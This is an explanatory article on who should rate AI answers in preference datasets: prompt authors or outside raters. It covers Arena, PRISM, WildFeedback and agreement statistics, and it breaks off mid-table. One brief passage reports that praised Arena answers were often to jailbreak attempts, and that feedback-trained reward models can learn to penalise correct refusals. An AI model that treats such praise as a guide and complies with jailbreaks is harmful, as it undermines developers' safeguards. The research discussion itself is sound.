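# Who should rate AI answers: the person who wrote the prompt or an outside rater

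## Who can judge an AI answer, and what the prompt leaves out

In preference rating, a person compares two or more AI answers to the same request and picks the one they like best. Companies train chat models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, on these choices, and public leaderboards use them to rank models. The judge may be the person who wrote the request or someone a company pays to compare answers to other people's requests.

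A prompt author is the person who wrote the request, or prompt, that the AI answered. This may be a real user or a participant whom researchers paid to write one. An outside rater judges answers to someone else's prompt. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) made a similar distinction between first-person and third-party perspectives, and noted that standard evaluation at the time relied entirely on third parties. They also distinguished preference from quality. For example, a reader can dislike a certain kind of story and still think it is a good one. The same judge can therefore give different answers to "which do you prefer?" and "which is better?"

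### From a vote to a trained model

A preference label records that a judge preferred one of two or more answers to a prompt. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set the pattern for training on such labels in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Their team at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The team used rankings for some 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, which gives each answer a single score that is high if the labelers would probably have liked it. In the last step, the chat model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the chat model toward answers that score higher, with a penalty for straying too far from where it started. The team ran this step on about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels,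 so any mistake the reward model learned from the labelers could spread to those prompts.

Leaderboards use the same kind of label. On Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the one that, in the words of Arena's *How It Works*, "best fits your needs". The vote counts toward the public rankings, and Arena shares some of this feedback with model developers.

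Both uses turn votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 in which the chance that one item beats another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

Equal scores give each side an even chance of winning a vote. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored side about a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores *r* that make the recorded votes most probable. On a leaderboard, *i* and *j* are two chat models, and Arena's *FAQ* describes its ratings in these terms. In a reward model, they are two answers to one prompt, and Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this as the standard way to build a reward model.

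In the formula, an answer's score depends only on the text of the prompt and the answer, not on who voted or why. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert lists what a reward model combines into that one number: helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste, but also the annotator's psychology and culture and the interface the annotator used.

Preference labels are now only one part of training. Lambert's textbook describes recipes for recent reasoning models that rely heavily on rewards a program can verify, such as a correct solution to a maths problem. Preferences are used for questions with no right answer to check against, such as "Which poem is better?" and "Which tone is kinder?", two examples from his lecture. The better answer to such questions depends heavily on who is asking.

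### A message to a landlord

Suppose a tenant, Dana, asks a chat model to write a message telling her landlord that she is moving out. One draft is three lines long, warm, and thanks the landlord for everything. The other is formal. It identifies the flat, states the notice period and asks about the deposit. Dana immediately picks the warm one. Her landlord is an old friend, they discussed the move over dinner, and she had already emailed the official notice, so the message is only a courtesy. An outside rater who sees only the one-line prompt reasonably picks the formal draft, because most landlords are not old friends and a tenant who gets the notice wrong can lose money.

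The author and the rater differ because the author has private context, meaning knowledge of their own situation, purpose and taste that the prompt leaves out. If the rater knew about the dinner and the email, they would probably change their choice.

Dana's label is right for her, but the prompt stored with it in a training set reads the same as it would from any other tenant. Her rating contains a lot of idiosyncrasy, the part of an author's rating that reflects that one person and would not hold for others sending the same prompt. If a hundred tenants send Dana's sentence and ninety of them, having ordinary landlords, want the formal draft, a reward model fitted to all hundred votes will score that draft about 2.2 points higher, the gap at which the formula gives 90%. The ten people in Dana's position will then get an answer that suits the other ninety. A reward model fitted to Dana's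 vote alone will favour the other draft. Because her vote reflects her friendship with her landlord, it is a good guide to her own message but not to what other tenants want.

Collecting one vote per prompt is common. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares its own dataset with two earlier ones, both of which had a single annotator per prompt. This may do limited harm in training, since a reward model pools many similar prompts and the odd cases can average out. A test that compares two models on a few hundred prompts benefits much less from this averaging.

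Dana's prompt is not unusually vague either. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to sort 3,580 prompts from five collections that researchers use to test chat models, with 2,500 of the prompts coming from Chatbot Arena. About 76% were open-ended, 19% were subjective, and 18% lacked something essential (a prompt could fall under several headings). Three language models judged which prompts needed more context, and all three agreed on 1,881, just over half. The models wrote an average of about nine follow-up questions for each of these. Some were about the person, such as their expertise, location or profession, and others were about how long or technical the answer should be and who its audience was. Human annotators rated about three quarters of the questions in a sample as important.

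Human evaluators agreed with one another more often when they received answers to those questions along with the prompt, but only by about 3 to 5 percentage points. This suggests that missing context explains some of the disagreement among outsiders but leaves much of it unexplained. The result is weaker evidence about the people who wrote the prompts, because a language model chose the answers to the questions and nobody consulted the writers.

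### When the author gets it wrong

This time Dana writes the same sentence, but she rents in England and has not yet given notice. The warm draft gives one month's notice and the formal draft gives two. Dana picks the warm one again because it sounds like her.

Dana has picked the wrong draft. Since 1 May 2026, private tenants in England have had to give two months' written notice, according to the government's *Renters' Rights Act overview for tenants*. The mistake is easy to make because the period used to be one month, as Wolverhampton Council notes in its guidance. Tenants owe rent until the notice runs out, so Dana could end up paying for a month in a flat she has left. Her friend could prevent this by text, because landlord and tenant may agree in writing on a shorter period. An outside rater who looks up the rule will choose the formal draft, and Dana would too if somebody told her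 the rule.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that labelers in general may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Prompt writers seem especially prone to this, since people often ask a question because they do not know the answer.

So we should trust some parts of the author's verdict more than others. Anyone with the government guide can check the notice period, but only Dana can judge whether a draft sounds like Dana. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions people reported for their own posts with the emotions outsiders read into them. Some of the self-reports looked spurious, but the researchers kept them because no outsider can verify what a writer felt.

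Prompt authors can also be inconsistent. In the experiment in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose which of two answers they would rather receive, and some judged the same pairs again in a second session. They chose the same answer in 68% of 75 repeated comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6%, not far above chance, when they had called it "slightly better".

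Seventy-five comparisons is a small sample. Ignoring ties, if each person has a settled preference but sometimes votes against it at random, independently in each session, then 68% consistency implies that about one vote in five goes against that preference (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Even a judge who knew the preference perfectly would match a single recorded vote only about 80% of the time.

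This affects how to interpret an agreement rate, the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. Researchers usually compare authors with outsiders through a relabelling study, in which new judges rate items that already carry the author's verdict. The highest agreement rate the judges can reach may be below 100%. Contractors in the OpenAI project agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which looks mediocre against 100% but rather good against a ceiling of 80%. However, the 80% figure comes from a different task, and the true ceiling for the contractors is unknown.

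### Six kinds of judge

Prompt authors who rate answers can be ordinary users or paid participants. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) collects votes from real users on their own prompts. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) instead paid 1,500 people to write prompts and score the replies. These participants also know their own opinions and taste, but they wrote their prompts because somebody asked them to. A participant who requests a message to a landlord, for example, may not need to send one.

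Some outside raters judge what the user wanted, while others say which answer they prefer themselves. The OpenAI contractors had to do the former, and Ouyang and colleagues conceded that because the labelers were not the users, they could misread what a user had meant. In Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues built, annotators choose the answer they like best, partly on prompts that the researchers set. Since they don't have to guess what anyone else wanted, their labels accurately record their own taste. Such labels may suit a developer who wants to learn how preferences differ across a population, but they are little help in finding out what Dana needed.

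Some judges qualify for reasons other than taste. *JudgmentBench* (2026) collects comparisons of legal work from human annotators, and *TaP* (2025) uses language models to produce the labels.

| Judge | Has to go on | Cannot know | Dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real user | Own situation, purpose and taste | Whether unfamiliar facts in the answer are right; what others sending the same prompt would want | Chatbot Arena, from Chiang and colleagues |
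| Paid participant writing prompts on request | Own opinions and taste | What they would have cared about with a real need behind the prompt | PRISM, from Kirk and colleagues |
| Outsider imagining the user | The prompt, the instructions, experience with many other prompts | What this author meant | InstructGPT rankings, from Ouyang and colleagues |
| Outsider giving a personal opinion | What they would like to receive themselves | What anyone else would like to receive | Community Alignment, from Zhang and colleagues |
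| Expert checker | Professional knowledge, such as the current notice period | The author's relationships, purpose and taste | *JudgmentBench* |
| AI judge | The text, plus whatever its training covered | Anything about the author that the text omits | *TaP* |

In *JudgmentBench*, about 66% of the annotators' above-chance preference for the better legal work was associated with length. That may be harmless, because careful legal work tends to be long. But some of the judges may also have been rewarding length itself, which is a reason for caution about the expert row, since the formal draft to Dana's landlord is the longer one.

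The AI judge is the cheapest rater to consult, and there is evidence that it can replace an outside rater. On a sample of 300 prompts in *TaP*, language models and human annotators agreed about 80% of the time or more, with a high of 90.33%, and the language models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. But the human annotators were outside raters who read a prompt and two answers, just as the models did, so these results don't show whether either would have agreed with the person who wrote the prompt.

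All six can choose only among the answers they are shown. If both drafts are stiff, Dana's label records which one she minds less. Zhang and colleagues measured how narrow the choice can be, using everyday prompts for which they had written answers reflecting different values. When models produced four answers to such a prompt in the usual way, the set included one that leaned toward traditional values only 15% of the time on average.

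How long labels stay useful also depends on whether the judges can be reached again. A reusable dataset is a set of prompts and judgments that can still train or test models released after it was collected. Next year's chat model will write a third version of Dana's message, and no existing label will compare it with the first two. A team can hire another outside rater that afternoon or run the AI judge again, but Dana has moved out and can't be asked, and nobody recorded the dinner. Kirk and colleagues used 21 different models to keep their data from going stale. This covers more kinds of answer, but the people who wrote the prompts still can't be asked to judge answers from newer models.

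## Collecting ratings from the people who wrote the prompts

Nobody can go back to Dana later, so a dataset contains only what its collector recorded while she was there. Collectors have made very different choices about what to record.

### Voting on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena began in April 2023 as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a prompt, and the site sends it to two anonymous models. Chiang and colleagues offered no ready-made prompts because they wanted variety and thought people would be more eager to use a free service if they could ask whatever they liked.

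The two answers appear side by side. A visitor who can't choose yet can keep chatting with both models, but few do, and conversations in the 2024 paper averaged 1.3 turns. The visitor then presses one of four buttons: the left answer is better, the right answer is better, it's a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

Hiding the models' names stops people from voting for a brand, but a visitor can still ask a model who made it. Chiang's team therefore searched for words such as "GPT" and "Anthropic" and dropped the conversations that contained them. Visitors can also pick two named models to compare, but Arena leaves those votes out of its rankings. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, a help page from November 2026, the site draws a new pair of models after each vote.

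The "both are bad" button matters because it lets Dana reject two stiff drafts instead of picking the one she minds less. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied about 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Voters rejected both answers 17.1% of the time on average, and they became more likely to do so over time.

The site then turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula. In the 2024 design, it more often showed pairs of models for which one more vote would reduce the uncertainty most, usually closely matched ones. To stop those match-ups from dominating the result, Chiang's team weighted each vote by one divided by the chance of showing that pair. If the site shows one pair four times as often as another, each vote on the first pair counts a quarter as much. Every score has a confidence interval, and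 a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Two models whose intervals overlap can therefore share a rank.

By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three votes each. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) put the total above 3 million by April 2025. The project has since become a company, first called LMArena and then Arena, a change it announced in January 2026. In a June 2026 post, *$100M in eight months*, its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors. That is roughly one vote for every eight or nine conversations, partly by design, because visitors can also chat with a single model in a mode that has no vote.

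The public vote log contains little information about the voters. The version that Chen and colleagues used records the two models, the vote, the time, the language of the prompt, some automatic tags, and a scrambled code that stands for the voter's network address. Researchers can use the code to follow returning voters, but only roughly, because a family sharing one connection may look like one voter and someone who votes at home and at work may look like two. The log also leaves out personal context, such as the fact that Dana's landlord is her friend.

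### What PRISM asked its authors

Kirk and colleagues collected far more information about each person. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a company that connects researchers with paid participants. They paid participants £9 an hour, and the task took 70 minutes on average.

Participants began with a survey in which they rated how important it was to them that a chat model be factual, safe, creative, in line with their own values and so on. They also wrote instructions for an ideal AI model and a short profile describing their beliefs and what mattered to them in life. The survey ended with questions about age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education and country.

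Next, the team asked each person for six conversations, two of each of three types. In an unguided conversation, they could talk about anything. In a values-guided one, they raised something important to them, such as work, religion or family. In a controversy-guided one, they raised something that people in their own community would disagree about. Participants chose the type before they wrote the opening prompt.

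Up to four of the 21 models answered that prompt. The participant scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the position as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show it, so that people wouldn't anchor on their earlier scores. The model with the highest score continued the conversation and gave two versions of each later reply, which the participant also scored. Afterwards participants rated how well their favourite had done on each of the qualities from the survey and how much each quality had influenced their choice, then wrote a comment in their own words.

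PRISM collected 8,011 conversations containing 68,371 scored answers. The team told the models to keep answers to about 50 words, because longer ones might score higher for length alone and tire the readers. Most of the models went over, and answers averaged 89 words. A separate hard limit cut some answers off abruptly. Because the scores are for short answers, they are a weak guide to how the same people would judge a long report or a page of code.

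Software grouped 70% of the opening prompts into 22 topics and left the rest unsorted. The instructions strongly affected what people wrote about. Controversy-guided prompts often concerned abortion or the Israel–Palestine conflict, while unguided ones leaned toward recipes, travel and popular culture. Personal background had a smaller effect. After allowing for conversation type, about 11% of the links between a demographic group and a topic were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. People over 55 asked about elections and travel more than people under 25, and participants from almost every other region asked about abortion less than Americans did. But conversation type and background together explained only about 3% of the variation in whether a person raised a given topic, averaged across the topics, so a collector can predict very little about what a particular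 person will ask from their demographics.

People from different backgrounds also preferred different answers even when they asked nearly the same thing. This pattern appeared across clusters of near-identical prompts, such as one in which seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists.

The second finding is that how important participants said a quality was in the survey was only weakly related to how much they later said it had influenced their choices. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to learn people's preferences from a questionnaire. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people may find it hard to say in the abstract what they want, or may give the answer they think researchers hope for. They also suggest that safety may never come up in a chat about recipes, and that a participant who values safety may still find a rude model more entertaining in a ten-minute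 paid chat. The relation may also be weak because the later ratings bunched near the top of the scale, which left less variation for the survey answers to predict.

The survey responses can still be true, because a person can care about safety in general and rarely need it. But a collector who wants to know which AI answer someone would choose should show them the answers.

PRISM also shows that people are far from agreeing on a best model. In the US sample, people preferred even the most popular model only 45% of the time when it was among the answers shown. When Kirk's team drew random groups of 100 participants, the top ten models changed places so often that their order was close to random.

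### Reading the verdict from the next message

Arena and PRISM both ask people for a judgment. Most users elsewhere never rate anything, but they do reply to the answers they get. Suppose Dana replies to the formal draft, "Too stiff, he's a friend and I already sent the official notice." She has rejected the draft and explained why without being asked, whereas a vote on Arena would have recorded only the rejection.

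In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a dataset from users' replies to ChatGPT. The conversations came from WildChat, a collection of chats with people who received free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing their logs. The researchers used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to search 148,715 conversations for signs of satisfaction, such as thanks or praise, and of dissatisfaction, such as asking for a revision or pointing out an error. It found such signs in about 13% of the conversations.

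When the team found a complaint, it marked the answer the user had complained about as rejected. GPT-4 then summarized what the user seemed to want and wrote a new answer to fit the summary, with an extra instruction to keep the answer safe. The two answers became one preference label. In a second version of the data, smaller models wrote both answers. Altogether the team produced 20,281 examples.

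Only part of such a label comes from the person who wrote the prompt. Dana rejected the formal draft, but she never saw the replacement, so nobody knows whether she would have liked it. When the team checked 500 examples, GPT-4 judged that more than 70% of its own preferred answers fitted the users' wishes, but it worked from its own summaries of those wishes. Models trained on the data beat models trained on a popular dataset of GPT-4's own ratings, again mostly as judged by GPT-4 or a closely related model. The method seems to produce useful training data, but there is no direct evidence that the people who complained would have been happier.

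GPT-4 can also misidentify complaints. Shi and colleagues measured its agreement with human annotators using Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The scores were 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, about the same as the agreement among the humans.

Users rarely say that they like an answer. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, classified 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat and found that 82% expressed no clear opinion, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. People who are happy with an answer tend to take it and move on. To find more positive feedback, Peng's team counted an engaged follow-up question as a mild sign of approval. This let them label 186,000 answers and train a reward model on them without any side-by-side comparisons.

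Their reward model did about as well overall as conventional models, including some much larger ones. It did better on the hardest part of a test that checks whether a reward model ignores length and style. They also found that the same amount of data produced a better model when it came from ten times as many users.

Anyone who copies this method risks training a reward model to penalize correct refusals, because users sometimes sincerely complain when a model refuses a dangerous request. Peng's team found and corrected 572 labels based on such complaints, about 0.3% of the data. Without those corrections, their smaller reward model's accuracy on cases where refusing is right fell from about 90% to under 29%.

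Praise can mislead in the same way. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) noticed in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that many of the Arena prompts that drew praise were attempts at jailbreaking, or getting a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. These users were praising the model for complying. Liu's team concluded that simply training models toward praised answers and away from criticized ones can make them worse. They also tried using the content of the complaints by having a stronger model rewrite the answer to address each one. This helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

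Researchers don't agree on how much feedback the logs contain. Liu and colleagues labelled whole conversations by hand and counted more than half of the later user messages as feedback, compared with 18% for Peng's team. Much of the difference probably comes from the definitions, because Liu's team counted a rephrased request, or a request for missing detail, as a complaint. An outside judge still has to decide what Dana's "make it shorter" means, but has the advantage of seeing her reaction.

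### Free or guided prompts, votes or sliders

HUMAINE, a more recent project described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), borrows from both Arena and PRISM. Its 23,404 paid participants in the UK and US chose their own topics and compared two unnamed models. Each participant had to send at least three messages, and the typical conversation lasted six turns. Participants then picked a winner or declared a tie on five separate questions. The four collections differ in most of their design choices.

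| Collection | Prompts | Verdict | What authors receive | What is on record about them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (Chiang and colleagues) | Anything | One of four buttons | Free use of the models | A code for the network address |
| PRISM (Kirk and colleagues) | Two each of three types | Hidden 1–100 score for each answer | £9 an hour | Survey, written profile, demographics |
| HUMAINE (Petrova and colleagues) | Any topic, three messages or more | Winner or tie on five questions | £9 an hour | Age, ethnicity, politics, country |
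| WildFeedback (Shi and colleagues) | Whatever people asked ChatGPT | GPT-4's reading of the next message | Free use of the model | The conversation and a user identifier |

Free prompts are the obvious choice for learning what people ask. Guided prompts are better for subjects on which people disagree, because most people otherwise ask about everyday matters. But the collector's instructions then affect the ranking. In PRISM, a small open model called Zephyr did well in controversy-guided conversations and much less well in unguided ones, while Anthropic's Claude 2 did the reverse. When Kirk and colleagues applied their ranking method to Arena's votes, OpenAI's models ranked higher than in PRISM and Zephyr ranked lower. The topics may explain this, but the participants and their reasons for taking part also differed. A collector who uses guidance should at least record which prompts it affected,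 as PRISM does, so that others can exclude them.

The choice between votes and sliders is less clear. Chiang and colleagues preferred votes because it is hard to get thousands of strangers to grade by the same standard, whereas anyone can say which of two answers they like better. But a slider also records how much better they think it is. If Dana gives the two drafts 90 and 30 while another tenant gives them 62 and 60, their votes would show only that both preferred the first draft. Researchers can also convert slider scores into votes later, but not the other way around.

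On the other hand, one person's 62 may be another's 90, and sliders encourage bad habits. The PRISM scores cluster at 1, at 100 and at 50, where the slider started. Kirk's team later wrote that it might have been better to have participants rank the answers, or to collect both rankings and ratings. That seems right, since asking people to pick the better answer and then say how much better it is takes a few seconds and keeps most of the information a slider gives.

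Asking raters more questions has diminishing returns. HUMAINE participants declared a tie on only 10% of comparisons when they chose an overall winner, but on 65% when asked about trust, ethics and safety. Many of those conversations probably never raised an ethical issue, so there was nothing to compare. The basic Bradley-Terry formula allows only a win or a loss, so Petrova's team used an extension that gives ties their own probability. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French government's Compar:IA arena, dropped the ties.

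### Paying people, and asking who they are

Volunteers are cheap, and there are more of them than any research budget could pay for. But the collector can't choose who they are and has little control over how much effort they make. Paying people gives some control over both. HUMAINE used an AI model to watch for one-word messages and copied text, and dropped anyone who received three warnings, under 1.6% of participants. The monitoring can't show that the rest cared about the answers. Payment gives people a reason to finish, and Kirk and colleagues admit that a participant might choose a bad model for the next few turns because it is more fun to talk to.

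Profiles of the people who wrote the prompts let researchers see whether groups want different things and correct for a lopsided sample. For example, if people over 55 make up 10% of the voters but 35% of the public, an analyst can count each of their votes three and a half times, but needs to know their ages to do so. Profiles also create a privacy risk. PRISM conversations cover religion, abortion, workplace disputes and intimate relationships, and the more a dataset reveals about an author, the easier it is to identify them. Kirk's team removed names, checked for contact details and made users of the data promise not to identify anyone, but they still list identification as a risk.

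A profile is also a poor place to look for private context. Dana's might say that she values honesty and family, but it would leave out the dinner with her landlord. That context applies to one request, so it is best to ask for it when she votes. The closest thing in PRISM is the comment at the end, where participants described what an ideal conversation would have looked like. A collector could go further by asking one short question for each prompt, such as "What do you need this for, and what should we know?" The reply would explain many odd-looking votes and give outside raters context they can use later.

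### How real is a paid prompt?

Prompts that people write for money look different from the ones they write for themselves. In the PRISM survey, 37% of participants said they used AI models for professional work and 27% for help with programming, but their prompts in the study were mostly questions, averaging 13 words, and their most common three-word phrase was "do you think". This is partly because the instructions called for two thirds of the conversations to be about values or controversy. Arena prompts, which people write for themselves, averaged about 95 tokens, or very roughly 70 words. A few long pasted documents could account for much of that average, but people rarely paste documents into a chat they don't need.

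Unpaid users don't always need the answers they ask for, however. Liu and colleagues point out that people visit Arena to evaluate models, so its conversations are shorter and include more odd cases and badly defined tasks than WildChat's. For example, a visitor may type a riddle only to see which model gets it wrong. WildChat's conversations are closer to everyday needs, but its users never compared two answers, so someone else has to work out what they thought of the answers they got.

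How much this matters depends on the request. A participant who asks for a letter to a landlord they don't have can judge whether the draft sounds nice, but not whether it would work. Someone who asks a model about abortion because a researcher suggested a controversial topic still has their own view of abortion. Ratings on commissioned prompts should therefore be fairly trustworthy for opinions and taste, and much less so for practical tasks. HUMAINE lets participants choose their topic, but this doesn't fully solve the problem, since they can choose one they don't care about. Asking participants to bring a task they already have to do that week would probably come closer to solving it.

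### Who is missing

Volunteer crowds leave out people who have never heard of the site or don't enjoy comparing chatbots. Outsiders can't tell how many people this excludes. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) criticizes the lack of information about voters' demographics and education. Arena describes its community as including AI enthusiasts, students, researchers and everyday users, but gives no figures. The 2024 paper does break down the conversations by language. English accounted for 77% and Chinese for 5%, and no other language reached 2%.

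Some evidence suggests that the missing people would vote differently. In HUMAINE, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic ones. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In the UK, it came second and tenth in those age groups. The volunteers on a public leaderboard are probably mostly young, though nobody has published the figures. If so, the leaderboard will overrate models like Magistral. Petrova and her co-authors work for Prolific, which makes money by supplying paid participants, so they have a commercial reason to find fault with volunteers. They have released their data, so others can check the age result.

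Paid samples also have gaps. HUMAINE covers only the UK and the US. PRISM matched its British and American samples to the census and recruited in 33 other countries, but participants had to be fluent in English and use a computer, because the task didn't work on phones. They were still disproportionately White, Western and educated, and 94% of those from the Middle East were from Israel. Recruiting in more countries wouldn't fix this if the instructions stayed in English. Compar:IA collects votes from people who write in French, and by July 2026 it had about 208,000 reactions to answers from at least 119 models.

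## Collecting ratings from people who did not write the prompts

A collector who can't find enough prompt writers of the right age, country or language can hire outside raters instead, and several of them can judge the same pair of answers. But the collector has to tell them what to judge, because "which answer is better?" can mean at least four things: which answer the asker would prefer, which the rater would prefer in the asker's place, which the rater likes more, or which better follows written criteria.

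Suppose a rater called Tom, who likes short messages and once lost a deposit to a landlord, compares two drafts written for Dana's one-line request. If the collector asks what Dana would want, Tom picks the formal draft, as most outsiders would. If the collector asks what he would want in her place, he also picks the formal draft, but because of his lost deposit. If the collector asks which draft he likes, he picks the short, warm one. If he has a checklist that requires a notice period, he picks the formal draft whatever his taste. The preference label has the same form in every case, so anyone who later mixes datasets needs to know which question each set of raters answered.

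### Guessing what the asker wanted

The contractors who ranked answers for OpenAI's InstructGPT models had to "infer the intent of the user who wrote the prompt", and to skip a prompt if its purpose was very unclear. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out OpenAI's models on a test page, and the contractors wrote some themselves. The instructions that Ouyang and colleagues published, which date from the final evaluation, told raters to reward an answer to the question the user meant to ask, even if the user had asked it badly, and to mark down an answer that assumed facts the prompt didn't give. A draft that mentioned the dinner with the landlord would break the second rule, even though Dana might love it. The rule is sensible for a product with many users, but it steers raters toward answers that suit a typical asker.

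For borderline cases, the instructions gave a different test: "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant" trying to help with this task? This is the second of the four questions, and it lets Tom's lost deposit affect his judgment in the cases where the prompt gives him the least guidance. The label doesn't record which test he used.

The priorities also changed during the project. Helpfulness to the user came first when contractors labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness usually came first in the final evaluation. A much more helpful answer could still be rated above a slightly more truthful one, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as legal or medical advice. A rater would have to decide, for example, whether a note to a landlord counts as legal advice. Ouyang's team also stopped asking whether an answer was "potentially harmful", because raters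 had to speculate too much about how people would use it.

### Giving a personal opinion

For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues told annotators to "rely solely on your own opinion and personal preferences" and to ignore what the company or other people might value. The dataset contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who earned between $28 and $90 an hour. In each round, annotators picked the best of four answers.

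A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, wrote the fixed opening prompts. The researchers told it to write as a user asking for help with everyday matters such as travel, shopping or a work email, and to avoid politics and health. Professional translators then put the 1,146 English prompts into the other languages. Because no real user needed answers to these prompts, raters had no asker's needs to guess, and it was natural to collect their own opinions.

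The annotators also wrote some opening prompts of their own, and they wrote every follow-up message in conversations of two to four rounds. The same person could therefore be an outside rater in the first round and a prompt author in the second. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 sets of a prompt and its answers, so researchers can see how opinions differ on a single request. Annotators explained 44% of their choices in writing, so a reader can sometimes tell whether a choice was based on tone, length or values.

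Like PRISM, the project missed people who couldn't read English, because it gave its instructions in English in all five countries. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that some needed help by video call.

Asking raters for their personal opinion is also right when the answer is for many readers. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 students compared AI answers with real posts from a question-and-answer site and chose the one they would "prefer to like or endorse". A like on such a site is a personal reaction, so the students didn't need to work out what the person who asked the question wanted.

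### Scoring against written criteria

Raters for the *Aya Model* (2024), an open multilingual language model, received guidelines and chose the answer that "adheres to the guidelines to the highest extent". They could also mark both answers as good, both as bad, or the prompt as incomprehensible. The last option is useful because an outside rater can't ask the author what a garbled prompt meant, and would otherwise have to guess its meaning or vote at random.

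Raters can also score AI answers against criteria instead of comparing two of them. For *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) hired professional scriptwriters to write everyday conversations, such as one in which a chef guides a beginner through a recipe. AI models then wrote their own versions of each next line. Five raters compared every version with the scriptwriter's line and scored how far the content matched, how far the style matched, and whether the AI's line was a reasonable continuation. This yes-or-no question about reasonableness worked better than the team's first approach, which was to ask which of two lines was more reasonable. Raters had struggled to rank two lines that both made sense, and they had agreed less often.

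Criteria leave raters less to guess about, but they cover only what their writer foresaw. No general checklist would mention that Dana's landlord is her friend. In this study, the standard for content and style was a line written by one scriptwriter, so a better answer that took a different approach would lose points.

### How much agreement is luck?

When several people rate the same items, researchers can calculate how often they agree, but raters who guess will also agree some of the time. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique, 2026) reports an agreement rate from a test of whether an AI booking assistant should adapt to its user's personality. The users were AI programs, each playing a trait such as agreeableness or introversion while booking a hotel or a restaurant. Human raters read two conversations and chose the system that the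 user would find more satisfying, or "About the same". Two people rated each of 175 pairs and agreed on 47.4% of them.

Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the agreement rate the researchers observed and *p_e* is the rate they would expect from chance. These raters chose "About the same" 22% of the time. If they split the other 78% evenly, they chose each system 39% of the time. Two people voting at random in those proportions would both choose the tie on 0.22 × 0.22, or 4.8%, of the pairs. They would both choose the first system on 0.39 × 0.39, or 15.2%, and both choose the second on another 15.2%, so *p_e* would be about 35%.

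Kappa is then (0.474 − 0.353) / (1 − 0.353), or about 0.19, which matches the 0.189 that Shoaeinaeini and her co-authors reported. The raters' agreement was about 12 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 65.

Some of the disagreement was only about when to call a tie. On the pairs where neither rater called one, they agreed 65.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.304. Chance alone gives about 50% agreement when only two verdicts are left, so agreement rates from studies with different numbers of options aren't comparable. The 72.6% agreement among OpenAI's contractors is better compared with the 65.1% than with the 47.4%.

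Kappa can also mislead when nearly all the verdicts are the same. In *PairPref* (2026), a test of how AI models use what they remember about a person, one annotator accepted all 200 pairs in a quality check and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but that is also the agreement expected by chance when one annotator accepts everything, so kappa is exactly 0. On another check the annotators agreed 97.75% of the time against 97.77% expected by chance, for a kappa of −0.010. The annotators rarely disagreed, but the items contained too few bad cases to show whether both would notice one. A dataset should therefore come with the agreement rate, kappa, and how often raters gave each verdict.

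Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups. Suppose five people each judge four pairs of drafts, and the first draft in each pair gets 5, 4, 3 and 0 votes. Five people form ten pairs of raters. All ten pairs agree when the vote is unanimous, six agree when it is 4–1, and four agree when it is 3–2. In total, 30 of the 40 pairs of raters agree, or 75%. The first drafts received 12 of the 20 votes, so chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.48.

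A low score means different things depending on what the raters had to judge.

| Question | Example | Why raters may disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Which would the asker prefer? | InstructGPT, from Ouyang and colleagues | They fill the gaps in the prompt differently |
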